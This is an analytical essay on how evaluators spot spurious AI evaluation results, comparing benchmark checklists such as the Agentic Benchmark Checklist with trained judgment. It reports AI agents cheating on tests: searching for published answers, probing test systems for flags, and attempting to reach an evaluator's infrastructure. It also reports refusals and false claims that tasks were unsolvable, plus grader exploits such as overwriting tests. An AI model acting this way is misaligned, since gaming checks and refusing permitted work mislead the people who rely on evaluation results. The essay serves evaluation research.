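# Recognizing spurious AI evaluation results: checklists or trained judgment

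## What a spurious evaluation result is, and how one arises

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Evaluators give the model tasks, record its work and score the results. A benchmark is an evaluation whose tasks and scoring method are kept fixed so that many models can take the same test. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, companies use them to choose what to buy, and government bodies use some of them to judge whether a model could help an attacker.

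An evaluation result is spurious when something other than the ability being tested produced it, even if the score was calculated correctly. A model may fail a task because the test computer lacks a program the task requires, which makes its score too low. It may also pass because someone had posted the answer on the web, which makes its score too high.

People who run many evaluations often catch spurious results. They notice a number that looks off, open the records of the runs, and find the fault. They disagree about whether anyone could write that skill down. Some think a good checklist would be enough, while others think the skill is judgment and comes only with practice. A middle position keeps the written procedure but leaves the verdict to a person. All three views depend on what the faults look like, which is easiest to see by following a single run.

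### One run, from instruction to grade

Many of the hard cases involve agents, which are models that use tools to work on a task over many steps. A common test for them is the capture-the-flag exercise, where the agent has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters called the flag.

The agent begins with a task instruction, which describes the target and the format of the flag. A language model only produces text, so evaluators put it in a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, prompts and a working loop. In one common design, ReAct, the model writes a message that may include a tool call, such as a Linux shell command. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output to the model, which then writes its next message. If a message contains no tool call, the scaffold adds a short prompt to continue. The commands take effect in the environment, which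 is the computer system, files and services in which the agent attempts the task. The loop stops when the agent submits the correct flag or reaches its text limit. A grader then decides whether the agent passed. For a flag, the grader can be a program that compares two strings. For other tasks, it may be a suite of test programs, an answer key, another AI model or a person.

The transcript, or log, is the full record of a run, including the instructions, the model's messages, its tool calls and their outputs. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide a run into inputs, execution and outputs. They point out that the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each contribute instructions, so even reconstructing what the agent saw can take some work. A pass rate records only whether each run passed, though the transcript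 may fill dozens of pages.

### Where the faults enter

The environment may be broken. τ-Bench Airline is a benchmark in which the agent acts as a customer service clerk. Kirgis and colleagues found that its tool for cabin upgrades changed only the price, so an agent could do what the task required and still fail. Faults like this normally lower the score, but they could also lead to an undeserved pass. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, once misconfigured a cyber task so that it was impossible to solve. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt failed, but if the model had found a flag there, it would have passed the impossible task.

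Grader errors occur at the end of a run, when the output is scored. On CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of published research, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numeric answers. Kirgis and colleagues report that this understated the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. Graders can also be too generous and raise the score. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) use the same category of fault for tests that reject valid alternatives and tests that accept trivially wrong outputs.

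Contamination is a model's exposure to the test tasks or their answers, in training or during the test, and it raises scores. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag exercises, and gave the agents web search. With no instruction against cheating, the agents passed 210 of 506 attempts (41.5%). In 78 of those passes, the agent had looked for published solutions online or probed its own test system for flags and evaluation files. Counting only passes with no sign of cheating, the rate was 26.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, eight of them with cheating. These look-ups leave a trace in the transcript, but a model that saw the solution in training can write it down directly, and a reader of the transcript sees only a quick success.

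The same experiment illustrates prompt sensitivity, where the wording of the instructions raises or lowers the score. Kouremetis and colleagues repeated the test with a plain instruction to solve the challenge legitimately, and again with a stern one that listed prohibited acts and threatened automatic failure. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 of the 23 tasks under the plain wording and 14 under the stern wording, without cheating in either. Each model had one try per task under each wording, so chance may explain part of the gap. Chance is less likely to explain the result for Grok 4.20, which under the plain wording ended 18 of its 23 tasks within six messages, 13 of them without calling a tool. Wording also affects contamination, as models tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks with no instruction and 8.5% with the stern one.

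Finally, a model may decline to do the task, and the grader, finding no flag, records a failure. This lowers the score, and evaluators then mistake unwillingness for inability. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a mild example. The comparison model gpt-oss-120b passed 11 of 40 Cybench tasks, but in several responses it offered general advice on solving the challenge without taking any of the steps. The report describes these as possible "soft refusals", as distinct from hard refusals, in which a model says outright that it will not help.

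Faults in evaluation tasks are common. Wang and colleagues had an AI auditor examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged a major fault in the instruction, environment or grading of 25.7% of them. People checked 56 of the major findings and confirmed 73% fully and 91% at least in part, so the true share may be somewhat below a quarter. But the auditor read only task files in that pass, so it could not have detected problems that appear only in the runs, such as a refusal or a web look-up.

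### The AI Security Institute's case study

In 2025 AISI published a study of its own cyber evaluations. It had run nine models as agents on 71 private capture-the-flag tasks, with ten attempts per task, for a total of 6,390 transcripts. The models came from two developers, which AISI anonymised as A and B, giving newer models higher numbers. The headline figures did not look alarming. Newer models solved more tasks, and the newest from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts.

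The researchers first read a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks. Then they counted messages, message types and tool calls in the transcripts in bulk. Finally, they searched for particular phrases and had another language model label individual messages, for example as a refusal or a request for more information.

AISI's own summary, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, reports that one agent "refused to comply with the task in 10% of its attempts" and another "triggered the provider's policy violation detector" in 30%. Several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, and said in about 30% of their messages that the task was unsolvable with the information provided. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although the instructions required one in every turn.

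The full case study assigns the percentages differently. In it, AISI attributes both to model B5, with a stock refusal in 10% of its transcripts and a usage-policy flag in 31%. Model B4 had refusals in 30% of its transcripts. A writer who cites a figure of about 30% therefore has to say whether it refers to B5's policy flags or B4's refusals.

B4 is the more serious case. About 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were variants of an apology and a refusal. The model usually submitted these through the flag-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Kirgis and colleagues later described hard refusals in this study as runs that the model abruptly ended. But B4's runs continued after each refusal, because the scaffold treated it as a wrong flag and let the model try again.

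How much the refusals distorted the result depends on how they were spread across tasks, because AISI counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. Had they fallen at random, B4 would have lost about three tries per task and little else, since the chance of ten refusals in a row would be below one in 100,000. But they probably did not fall at random. AISI plotted ten failed attempts on tasks that no model had solved, and in seven of them B4 hardly used the command line or Python. The sample is small and hand-picked, but if refusals cluster on particular tasks, extra attempts do not help, and B4's failures on those tasks are not evidence about its ability. AISI drew roughly that conclusion, saying it could not comment on whether B4 could solve tasks that the model had not attempted.

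The study did not rerun B4 with the refusals fixed, so nobody knows how many more tasks it would have solved. The resignations are even harder to classify. An agent that says a task is impossible may have given up too early, in which case a better prompt might help, or it may have run out of ideas, which looks like inability from outside. AISI thought changing the prompts might raise the low rates of tool use. It had only spot-checked the language model's labels, and it recommended proper statistical validation.

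### How the verdict on each run sets the score

In an invented example, an agent makes 100 attempts and passes 30. It refuses in 20, the environment is broken in 10, and the other 40 are ordinary failures. Someone later reads the passing attempts and finds that 12 used leaked answers.

| The 20 refusals and 10 broken runs | The 12 passes with leaked answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures | count as passes | 30 of 100 = 30% |
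| dropped | count as passes | 30 of 70 = 43% |
| dropped | count as failures | 18 of 70 = 26% |
| dropped | dropped | 18 of 58 = 31% |

The agent did the same things in every row, so the score moved from 26% to 43% only because the verdicts changed. The raw score of 30% is close to the 31% in the last row because errors in opposite directions nearly cancel. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that the runs behind it were sound.

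Dropping runs assumes that they would have gone like the ones that remain, so it isn't a neutral choice. If the agent refused mainly on the hardest tasks, dropping the refusals makes it look better than it is. Without that assumption, we can only give a range for the agent's true pass rate. Of these 100 attempts, 18 were clean passes, 40 were ordinary failures, and 42 didn't show how an honest attempt would have ended. The true rate on these attempts could be anywhere from 18%, if all 42 would have failed, to 60%, if all would have passed.

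Whether a result is spurious also depends on the question being asked. Refusals should probably count as failures when an evaluator wants to know how useful the model will be as sold, since customers will encounter them too, but they should not when the evaluator wants to know what an attacker could do after getting around them.

Counting a cheated pass as a failure can be too strict. Of the 506 attempts with no instruction against cheating, 132 (26%) were clean passes. When Kouremetis and colleagues gave the same models the stern instruction on the same tasks, clean passes rose to 174 (34%). The most likely explanation is that, without the instruction, the models had looked up some answers they could have worked out. If so, 26% understated their ability and 41.5% overstated it.

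METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in this evaluation that the result depended mainly on how the cheating was scored. Under its usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, as R&D World reported, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, which was so wide because several of the longest tasks then had no data left. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

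### Two kinds of checklist, and three acts

A checklist is a written list of items to do or confirm, each short enough to answer quickly. People use checklists in two ways. With a read-do list, a person reads each item and carries it out before moving to the next, as a cook follows a recipe. With a do-confirm list, the person works from training and memory, then stops at a set point and goes down the list to make sure nothing is missing.

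Evaluators could use either kind of list. A read-do list would suit the hour before a cyber evaluation. The evaluator would start the environment, run every tool once, and submit a correct flag and a wrong one to check that only the correct one passes. Someone who worked through those items carefully would have had a fair chance of finding AISI's unsolvable task before any model attempted it. A do-confirm list fits better after the runs. The team reads transcripts in whatever way it thinks best, then confirms that someone has opened the longest and the shortest, searched for refusals and looked at what the agents typed into web search. AISI made one check that would fit on such a list. It looked for transcripts with fewer than two messages from the model, which would have pointed to a lucky guess or a broken grader, and found none. An evaluator who objects to being told how to read transcripts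 may still accept a list of things to confirm afterwards.

It also matters whether a checklist is meant for noticing that a result is odd, finding the cause, or deciding how to score it. Arguments about checklists tend to treat these separate tasks as one. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe a case where the tasks can be told apart. They ran agents on Cybench and got an unexpectedly low score. To notice that it was low, they needed an idea of what the score should have been, which no single transcript could have given them.

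Dubois and colleagues had to read transcripts to find the cause. In several low-scoring runs, the agent had declined key steps as too dangerous or had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" caught only a few of these runs, because models phrase refusals in many ways. The team then wrote a rubric describing what counts as a refusal and how severe it is, and had a language model apply it to whole transcripts. They had to revise the rubric because some agents had abandoned the task, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the environment had a fault. The team decided to class these runs as indirect refusals, though a hurried reader who believed the agents would have attributed them to a broken environment.

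The scoring was still undecided after that, because the rubric's category for agents that show some refusal and then make meaningful progress does not settle whether a run was a fair attempt. Evaluators also do not always work through the acts in order. Kouremetis and colleagues excluded Grok 4.20's run under the plain wording because it contained no valid attempts, and they did not need to know why the model had stopped. METR, by contrast, had found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and could describe how the model did it, but still had no score it was willing to endorse.

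## The case for written checklists

Supporters of checklists argue that evaluations keep going wrong in the same few ways. Once experts have seen a kind of fault, they can write a question that checks for it, and a newcomer can work through the list of questions. The newcomer doesn't need an expert's sense of when a number looks wrong, because they check every item whether or not anything seems suspicious.

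Researchers who have classified benchmark faults have produced short lists. Wang and colleagues used three categories (instruction, environment and evaluation). Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, used four, mainly differing by giving wrong reference answers their own category. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any grading fault fits a category as broad as "evaluation". Tu and colleagues also split their categories into 14 narrower ones, and they expect some of those to need extending for benchmarks outside science. But the faults do cluster by subject. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, instructions caused 65% of the major issues in mathematics benchmarks, while evaluation faults made up 57% of the issues in retrieval benchmarks. A checklist for one subject can therefore list the most likely faults first.

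A checklist may also catch defects that experts miss. ScienceAgentBench is a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, which its creators and nine subject experts reviewed in several rounds. Tu and colleagues then had AI models work through a written protocol for each task, and the benchmark's creators confirmed 12 of the defects the models found. In one task, the instruction named one data file and the reference solution opened another. In another, the instruction asked for molecules in a chemical notation called SMILES, but the grader searched the answer for drug names. Someone with no knowledge of chemistry could notice either mismatch by comparing two files. Tu and colleagues suggest that benchmark creators become fixed on their own solution and stop seeing what they left unsaid, in which case experience is a poor safeguard for people checking their own work.

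### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give the most developed list of this kind in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They surveyed 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI developers had used between January 2024 and March 2025, or that had won academic awards. They based the list on good practice in those benchmarks, published reports of faults, advice from fields such as software testing, and their own experience building benchmarks.

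The list has 43 items in three groups. Ten concern task validity, meaning an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Twenty concern outcome validity, meaning the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent solved the task. The other 13 concern what the developers report about the benchmark and its flaws.

The one-page version, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, includes some task-validity items that are plain matters of fact, such as "Residual data or state are fully cleared between runs" and "Setup does not change over time (e.g., no live website)". Only some of the outcome items apply to each benchmark, depending on how its grader works. If the grader searches the agent's reply for a phrase, it has to handle negation, since "not refundable" contains "refundable". If the grader is an AI model, the developers need evidence that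 it agrees with people. Each item scores one point or none.

Zhu and colleagues applied the list to ten of the 17 benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. They then ran experiments to measure how much some of these faults mattered.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP file that the agent could reach. The agent could list and overwrite the file's contents without the password. If it replaced the tests with one that always succeeds, it would score 100% without doing any of the jobs. In OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser no longer worked because live websites had changed their layouts, addresses or functions. This lowered a leading open-source agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

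They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent slips a SLEEP command into a database query and learns about the database's contents from how long the reply takes. The grader only searched the database log for the word SLEEP, so agents could pass by putting it anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it. This raised measured performance by 32.5 percentage points. Another attack required the agent to make the application contact a forbidden server. Agents consistently passed in trial runs, which made the researchers suspicious. They found that an agent could contact the server directly because both were on the same network. Success rates fell by 10% after they fixed this.

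### τ-bench through five items

The airline section of τ-bench shows what working through a checklist involves. After each conversation, the grader compares the airline's database with its expected state. For some tasks, it also checks that the agent's reply contains a certain piece of text. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. In these tasks, the database stays the same whether the agent looks up the ticket and correctly declines or ends the conversation at once.

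The scores in the table below come from Zhu and colleagues, and the second column gives one way a newcomer could try to answer each item.

| Item | What a newcomer could do | What they would find | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reports results of trivial agents (e.g., one that does nothing)" | Search the benchmark's paper for such a result | No such result | Fail |
| "Ground truth is complex to prevent trivial state modifications" | Run an agent that does nothing | It passes 38% of airline tasks | Fail |
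| "Is robust against systematically listing all possible answers" | Run an agent that replies with the whole database | It passes 40% of airline tasks | Fail |
| "Each task is verified to be solvable" | Read how the developers checked the tasks | The developers describe such a check | Pass |
| Is "free of vulnerabilities that could be exploited to pass evaluations without completing tasks" | Look again at the two trivial agents | Both pass more than a third of the tasks | Pass |

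The do-nothing agent is the best argument for checklists in this literature. Writing it takes a few lines of code and no knowledge of airlines or language models, yet it scored 38% on τ-bench's airline section, where an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%. The 35% therefore can't be read as a plain measure of skill. The test also separates good graders from bad ones. On the retail section, where only 6% of the tasks are impossible by design, the same program scored 6%.

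The scores in the last row of the table are hard to defend. Zhu and colleagues passed τ-bench on that item and commented that they had found no vulnerabilities, although their own trivial agents had exploited two. They failed WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, on the same item because a do-nothing agent passed 4.4% of its tasks. They passed KernelBench, which tests whether models can write code for graphics processors, even though its reference answer stays in memory where the agent's code can read it. The scoring may be inconsistent because this item describes a conclusion, while the first three describe something to look up or run.

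### METR's guidelines for reading failures

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is mainly for examining benchmarks. None of its 43 items covers a model that refuses to try, which was the main problem in the AI Security Institute's cyber runs. METR had written guidelines for examining a model's failures in 2024. It wanted to estimate what a model could do after moderate further work on its prompts, tools and training, since someone who stole the model might do that work. Under the guidelines, evaluators practise on a development set of tasks and then score the model on a separate test set. They sort the failures they see into three classes.

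A spurious failure has nothing to do with the model's underlying ability. A bug fix, a little training or a small change to the scaffold would remove it, and the same fix would work on almost any other task. Examples include ethical refusals and runs in which the scaffold cut off the end of the instructions. Evaluators should fix the problem and rerun the task, patch the run and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. The last option is generous, and in the invented example of 100 attempts it would raise the score from 30% to 60%.

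A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to reduce such failures on the development set, but any that occur on the test set still count as failures.

METR's third class, tradeoffs, covers failures with an easy fix that would hurt performance on other tasks. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but cause mistakes on others. Evaluators can treat a tradeoff as spurious, or they can work on it in the development set and accept whatever failures remain.

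METR listed dozens of examples under these headings, and the lists of bugs could go into a checklist almost unchanged. For example, the scaffold may give the model the wrong syntax for a tool. The task may depend on a free web service that has closed, or on a site that blocks anything resembling a bot. A run may sit in a queue so long that a timed exercise expires.

METR also listed red flags that an evaluator can see in the scores before opening a transcript. One is high variance between runs of the same task. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten, the instructions may be ambiguous, the environment may sometimes crash, or a lucky guess may earn most of the marks. Another is a success rate that doesn't fall from near 100% on the easiest tasks to near zero on the hardest. Low scores on easy tasks suggest that something is hindering the model, while successes on very hard tasks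 suggest that guessing works. These flags are a partial written account of how an expert notices that a score looks wrong. Checking the pattern across difficulty requires a reliable ranking of the tasks, which not every benchmark has.

METR's most useful idea for the checklist view is a criterion for spurious failures that come from a model's dispositions, such as refusing, giving up early or waiting for permission. An attentive person who can follow complex instructions should be able to detect and correct these failures without subject expertise or special knowledge of the task. The same failure should also recur, mostly in the same direction, and it should be possible to train GPT-4 to spot it with high accuracy.

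This is close to what the checklist view needs, but METR offered it as part of the definition, not as a finding. A failure that only a specialist could detect would not belong in the class. METR had no data on how many of the failures that matter do belong to it. It said it had not yet run a full evaluation by this method or confirmed by experiment that its classes were natural groups, and it called its recommendations informed guesses.

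Telling the classes apart also takes some skill. METR classed giving up on a task with plenty of allowance left as a spurious failure, and giving up too easily on a particular approach as a tradeoff. Some of the AI Security Institute's agents declared a task unsolvable and stopped. To classify those runs, a reader has to know whether the agent had other approaches worth trying, which in a hacking exercise requires knowing how to hack.

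### Objections

Critics can point out that experts had to find the faults before anyone could write the items. In their published table of item sources, Zhu and colleagues attribute the item on trivial agents to lessons from τ-bench. All ten benchmarks they scored were also among the 17 they had surveyed. τ-bench fails the item on trivial agents, which is not very surprising because its own faults inspired that item.

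A supporter would answer that experts need to find each kind of fault only once, and that the list should be judged by whether it works on benchmarks it did not come from. CVE-Bench was not among the 17 benchmarks behind the list. Zhu and colleagues filed its SLEEP fault under an item drawn from good practice in τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, so a lesson did carry over. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, later reworked some of the items into AI scanners, which found verified faults in five widely used benchmarks. But Yuxuan Zhu is the lead author of both CVE-Bench and the checklist, so the CVE-Bench repair shows how the list helps people who already know a benchmark well, not what a newcomer would have caught.

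The wording of the items is a bigger problem. One outcome item requires the correct answer to be "sufficiently complex to prevent guessing", but only someone who knows how agents guess can judge what is sufficient. A task item requires tool versions to be "clearly specified". Zhu and colleagues failed MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, on this item because its prompt didn't give the Python version. They passed Cybench because the agent could check the versions, but an agent on MLE-bench could presumably do the same.

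Even the SLEEP fault fits its checklist item badly. The item, "Ground truth includes all states achievable after success", is about real successes that a grader might miss, but the CVE-Bench grader accepted attempts that had failed. A newcomer who took the item literally could have ticked it without noticing the fault.

Checklist developers can respond by replacing adjectives with actions and numbers. Mohl and colleagues chose the Agentic Benchmark Checklist over other groups' quality scorecard and evaluation factsheet because it was the most comprehensive and was written for agents. To adapt it, they set aside eight of the 30 validity items as unsuited to transcript review, merged overlapping items on guessing, and wrote a scale from 0 (no evidence of a fault) to 3 (a fault that changes pass rates). They also calculated how many transcripts would be enough to read. If 5% of a benchmark's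 transcripts contain a certain fault and a human reader notices it 80% of the time, each transcript has a 4% chance of producing a finding. The chance of reading 75 transcripts without a finding is then 0.96 to the power of 75, or about 5%. Two people could carry out the item "Read 75 transcripts chosen at random and report any instance of this fault" in the same way, although the 80% is an assumption and a less alert reader would need more transcripts.

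Existing forms, such as model cards and datasheets, document a trained model, a dataset or a benchmark. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) proposes a form for the evaluation run itself, with five fields: the benchmark, the software around the model, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began scoring papers without written rules but had to write some by the fourth paper. One rule is that a failure breakdown needs named categories, a count for each, and a link to tasks, so a paragraph about typical mistakes doesn't count. Eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, against 0.66 for four older benchmarks of simpler design, and none of the eight gave the cost of running the models.

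Applying the rules still required judgment. The paper on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, got half a point for model settings because it reported the sampling method and that each model had one try, but not the software that ran its open model. The paper on AgentBench also left out this software but got a full point. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the AgentBench score borderline and expect that a second auditor could fairly change two or three scores.

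A completed checklist may also make people stop looking for problems. Cybench passed all 12 of the validity items that applied to it, but when Kouremetis and colleagues ran it with web search, agents cheated in many of their successful runs. Zhu and colleagues had passed Cybench on isolating the agent from the answers because the agent could not directly reach the container that held them. That was true, but it was not enough once the agent had a search tool. Zhu and colleagues did mark Cybench down in the reporting group for having no protection against contamination, so the completed checklist included a warning, though not in the validity scores.

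Developers can also fill in the list for their own work. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment banking tasks, has a short appendix in which its developers say that it meets all the relevant criteria. They add that an agent that does nothing would score zero because it would produce no files to grade. That reasoning is sound, but readers have to take most of the other items on trust.

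Some items reward an analysis for existing, whether or not it is right. One reporting item calls for a quantitative estimate of the harm done by flaws that developers can't remove. As a model answer, Zhu and colleagues use BIRD, in which models turn questions into database queries. A check of 500 tasks had found that 11.65% of the reference answers were wrong. They write e for that share and p₀ for a model's measured score, and estimate its true score as

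p = p₀(1 − e) + (1 − p₀)e = e + (1 − 2e)p₀.

The formula assumes that a wrong reference answer always reverses the verdict. It lowers the leading system's score from 74.9% to about 69%, which is believable. But it raises the score of the weakest model in the paper's table from 6.3% to about 16%, because it counts every failure on a task with a faulty reference answer as a correct answer. A weak model that fails such a task has more likely given a different wrong answer. A reviewer using the checklist would see a formula with confidence intervals and award the point.

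Supporters can fairly reply that people trusted these benchmarks before any checklist existed, when they had less reason to. A ticked item at least records a claim that someone else can test, as in the per-item scores of Zhu and colleagues. A sensible precaution is to record which set-up each answer applies to and redo the answer when the tools, scaffold or websites change.

### Agreement between people using the same list

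If a checklist replaces judgment, two people who apply it to the same benchmark should give the same answers. There is little evidence on whether they do. Zhu and colleagues published a single score for each item. Moghadasi and Ghaderi relied on a single auditor and name adding a second as the obvious next step. Mohl and colleagues had five reviewers, who settled ambiguous cases as a group. Discussion probably improved those verdicts, but group verdicts don't show how often the reviewers would have agreed independently.

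The best measurement comes from *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), in which two outside coders applied a fixed rubric with eight dimensions to 16 benchmarks. They had to support their scores with quotations, and they agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. Raw agreement can overstate reliability when a rubric has few possible scores, because two people guessing would often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The coders' kappa was 0.87, which is high.

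The coders agreed less where the rubric's wording was open to interpretation. For the first 11 benchmarks, kappa on one dimension was only 0.577, because they disagreed about where one score ended and the next began. They later disagreed about a benchmark called HELM, whose measures of explanation one coder thought would help users who want to verify an answer and the other thought served only researchers. The rubric also dealt with what a benchmark measures, which a coder can usually settle from its documentation. Deciding whether a failed run was the model's fault requires interpreting what an agent did over hundreds of messages, and a kappa of 0.87 on documents is weak evidence of how well two newcomers would agree on that.

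## The case for trained judgment

People who favour trained judgment can accept checklists, but they claim that a checklist helps only someone who can already read a transcript, and that this is the skill in dispute. If they are right, an organisation that wants to catch spurious results should have newcomers work beside experienced evaluators for some months, because giving them a 43-item checklist won't help much.

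Advocates of trained judgment argue that applying a rule takes judgment the rule doesn't supply, that experts notice problems before they can explain them, and that new models fail in ways nobody anticipated when writing the checklist.

### Applying a rule

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then following it. A person can consult a rule badly, by picking the wrong one or misjudging whether it covers the case. If consulting a rule well required first consulting another rule, she would have to consult that one well too, and the endless series would keep her from ever acting. So people must sometimes act intelligently without first consulting a rule. In an earlier lecture, *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle imagined a strong chess player who teaches a weak one every maxim he knows. The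 pupil may memorise them all and still play badly, because he can't see which one fits the position on the board.

Transcript reviewers still have to interpret a rubric after tightening it. Kirgis and colleagues wrote a five-step procedure for deciding whether a failed run on τ-bench's airline section was the benchmark's fault. The reviewer confirms that the run failed, then checks whether the agent broke the airline's written policy and whether it reasonably did what the customer asked. If the agent did nothing wrong, the reviewer looks for a conflict or an ambiguity in the task, and blames the benchmark only if that best explains the failure. The second step counts minor deviations as compliance where the policy is ambiguous, so the reviewer has to decide which deviations are minor and which passages are ambiguous. Definitions of "minor" and "ambiguous" would also have contained words to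 interpret.

Ryle's regress applies equally to a cake recipe, so it shows that someone has to use some judgment, but not how much or whether that person must be an expert. In one of the airline tasks, the instructions mention a "wasted" certificate without defining the term. Any fluent reader could see that this is unclear, even one who had never run an evaluation. Running an agent that does nothing takes even less judgment. Deciding whether a hacking agent gave up while it still had good options takes someone who can hack. The regress is the same in all three cases, so an organisation can't use it to decide which checklist items to trust to a newcomer.

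Some philosophers also reject Ryle's first step. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, in *Knowing How* (2001), argue that people act on knowledge all the time without first calling it to mind. Someone leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, without thinking about it. Stanley and Williamson conclude that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. But a person who can't cycle may watch a cyclist and know that this is a way to ride a bicycle. They reply that the skilled rider grasps the same fact in a practical way, which the onlooker lacks. So even if an expert's skill consists of facts, writing them in a checklist may not pass it on.

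Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." He gave the example of picking out a familiar face from a huge crowd, which people can do but usually can't explain. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he described a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student can't see the features of the lungs that a radiologist is discussing. After some weeks of looking and listening, he stops noticing the ribs and begins to see the lungs. A newcomer who opens an 800-message transcript next to an experienced evaluator is probably in a similar position.

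Polanyi knew of a possible counterexample. Police sometimes give a witness pictures of noses, mouths and other features to assemble into a likeness. This lets her communicate something she could not put into words. Polanyi answered that she still has to match the features she remembers to the pictures, and can't say how she does it. That's true, but ordinary witnesses can do this without any training. An expert who can't explain a verdict may therefore only lack the right means of explaining it. Psychologists have tested this by interviewing experts about particular decisions.

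### Noticing before explaining

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 fireground commanders, who direct crews at fires, about difficult incidents. The researchers identified 156 points where the commander could have acted differently. They looked for signs that the commanders had compared options, as textbooks on decision-making recommended, but seldom found any. At about four-fifths of these points, the commander had recognised the situation as a familiar type and acted on that.

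Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. In his model, a person who recognises a situation also knows which cues matter, which goals are realistic, which action usually works and what should happen next. She imagines carrying out that action and adopts it if she foresees no problem. If events depart from her expectations, she has reason to think she has misread the situation, even if she doesn't yet know how.

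In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein gives the example of a lieutenant who led his crew into a one-storey house to put out what seemed to be a small kitchen fire. They sprayed it, and it flared up again. He felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. The lieutenant attributed his decision to extrasensory perception, but the interview led to a more ordinary explanation. The room had been too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire, and the water should have had more effect.

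Experienced evaluators also have expectations, and evaluators found some of the faults described earlier when a result didn't match what they expected. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious of CVE-Bench because agents kept passing, and Dubois and colleagues opened their transcripts because a Cybench score was too low. CORE-Bench, the benchmark on reproducing published research, provides a more detailed example.

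In late 2025, the CORE-Bench team reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with its standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 had scored 51% with the same scaffold. About a week later, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes both models, told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold for programming, and that he had found grading errors. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Sayash Kapoor (2025) describes the three days of checking that followed. Switching to Claude Code raised the score to 78%. The team then checked the model's answers by hand, regraded eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth, which depended on a dataset at a dead web address. The final score was 95%.

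A new model scoring below its predecessor should make an expert suspicious. But Kapoor doesn't explain what made Carlini look into the result, and Carlini, as an Anthropic employee, would have had other reasons to try Anthropic's scaffold. The people who built the benchmark and the scaffold were best placed to find the 42% score odd, but they had published it. A checklist could also easily include an instruction to check the set-up whenever a new model scores below the one it replaces.

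There is less evidence about HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses. Kirgis and colleagues report in one line that a scoring bug understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. They don't describe how METR found the bug, but METR probably didn't find it from the score alone. METR's (2026) release of version 1.1 of its task suite listed Sonnet 4.5's earlier time horizon as 122 minutes, with a confidence interval of 59 to 252. A 16% error is too small to notice in a figure that uncertain. For that release, METR removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scoring function had errors. A team can find such faults by reviewing the tasks one at a time, even when no score looks strange.

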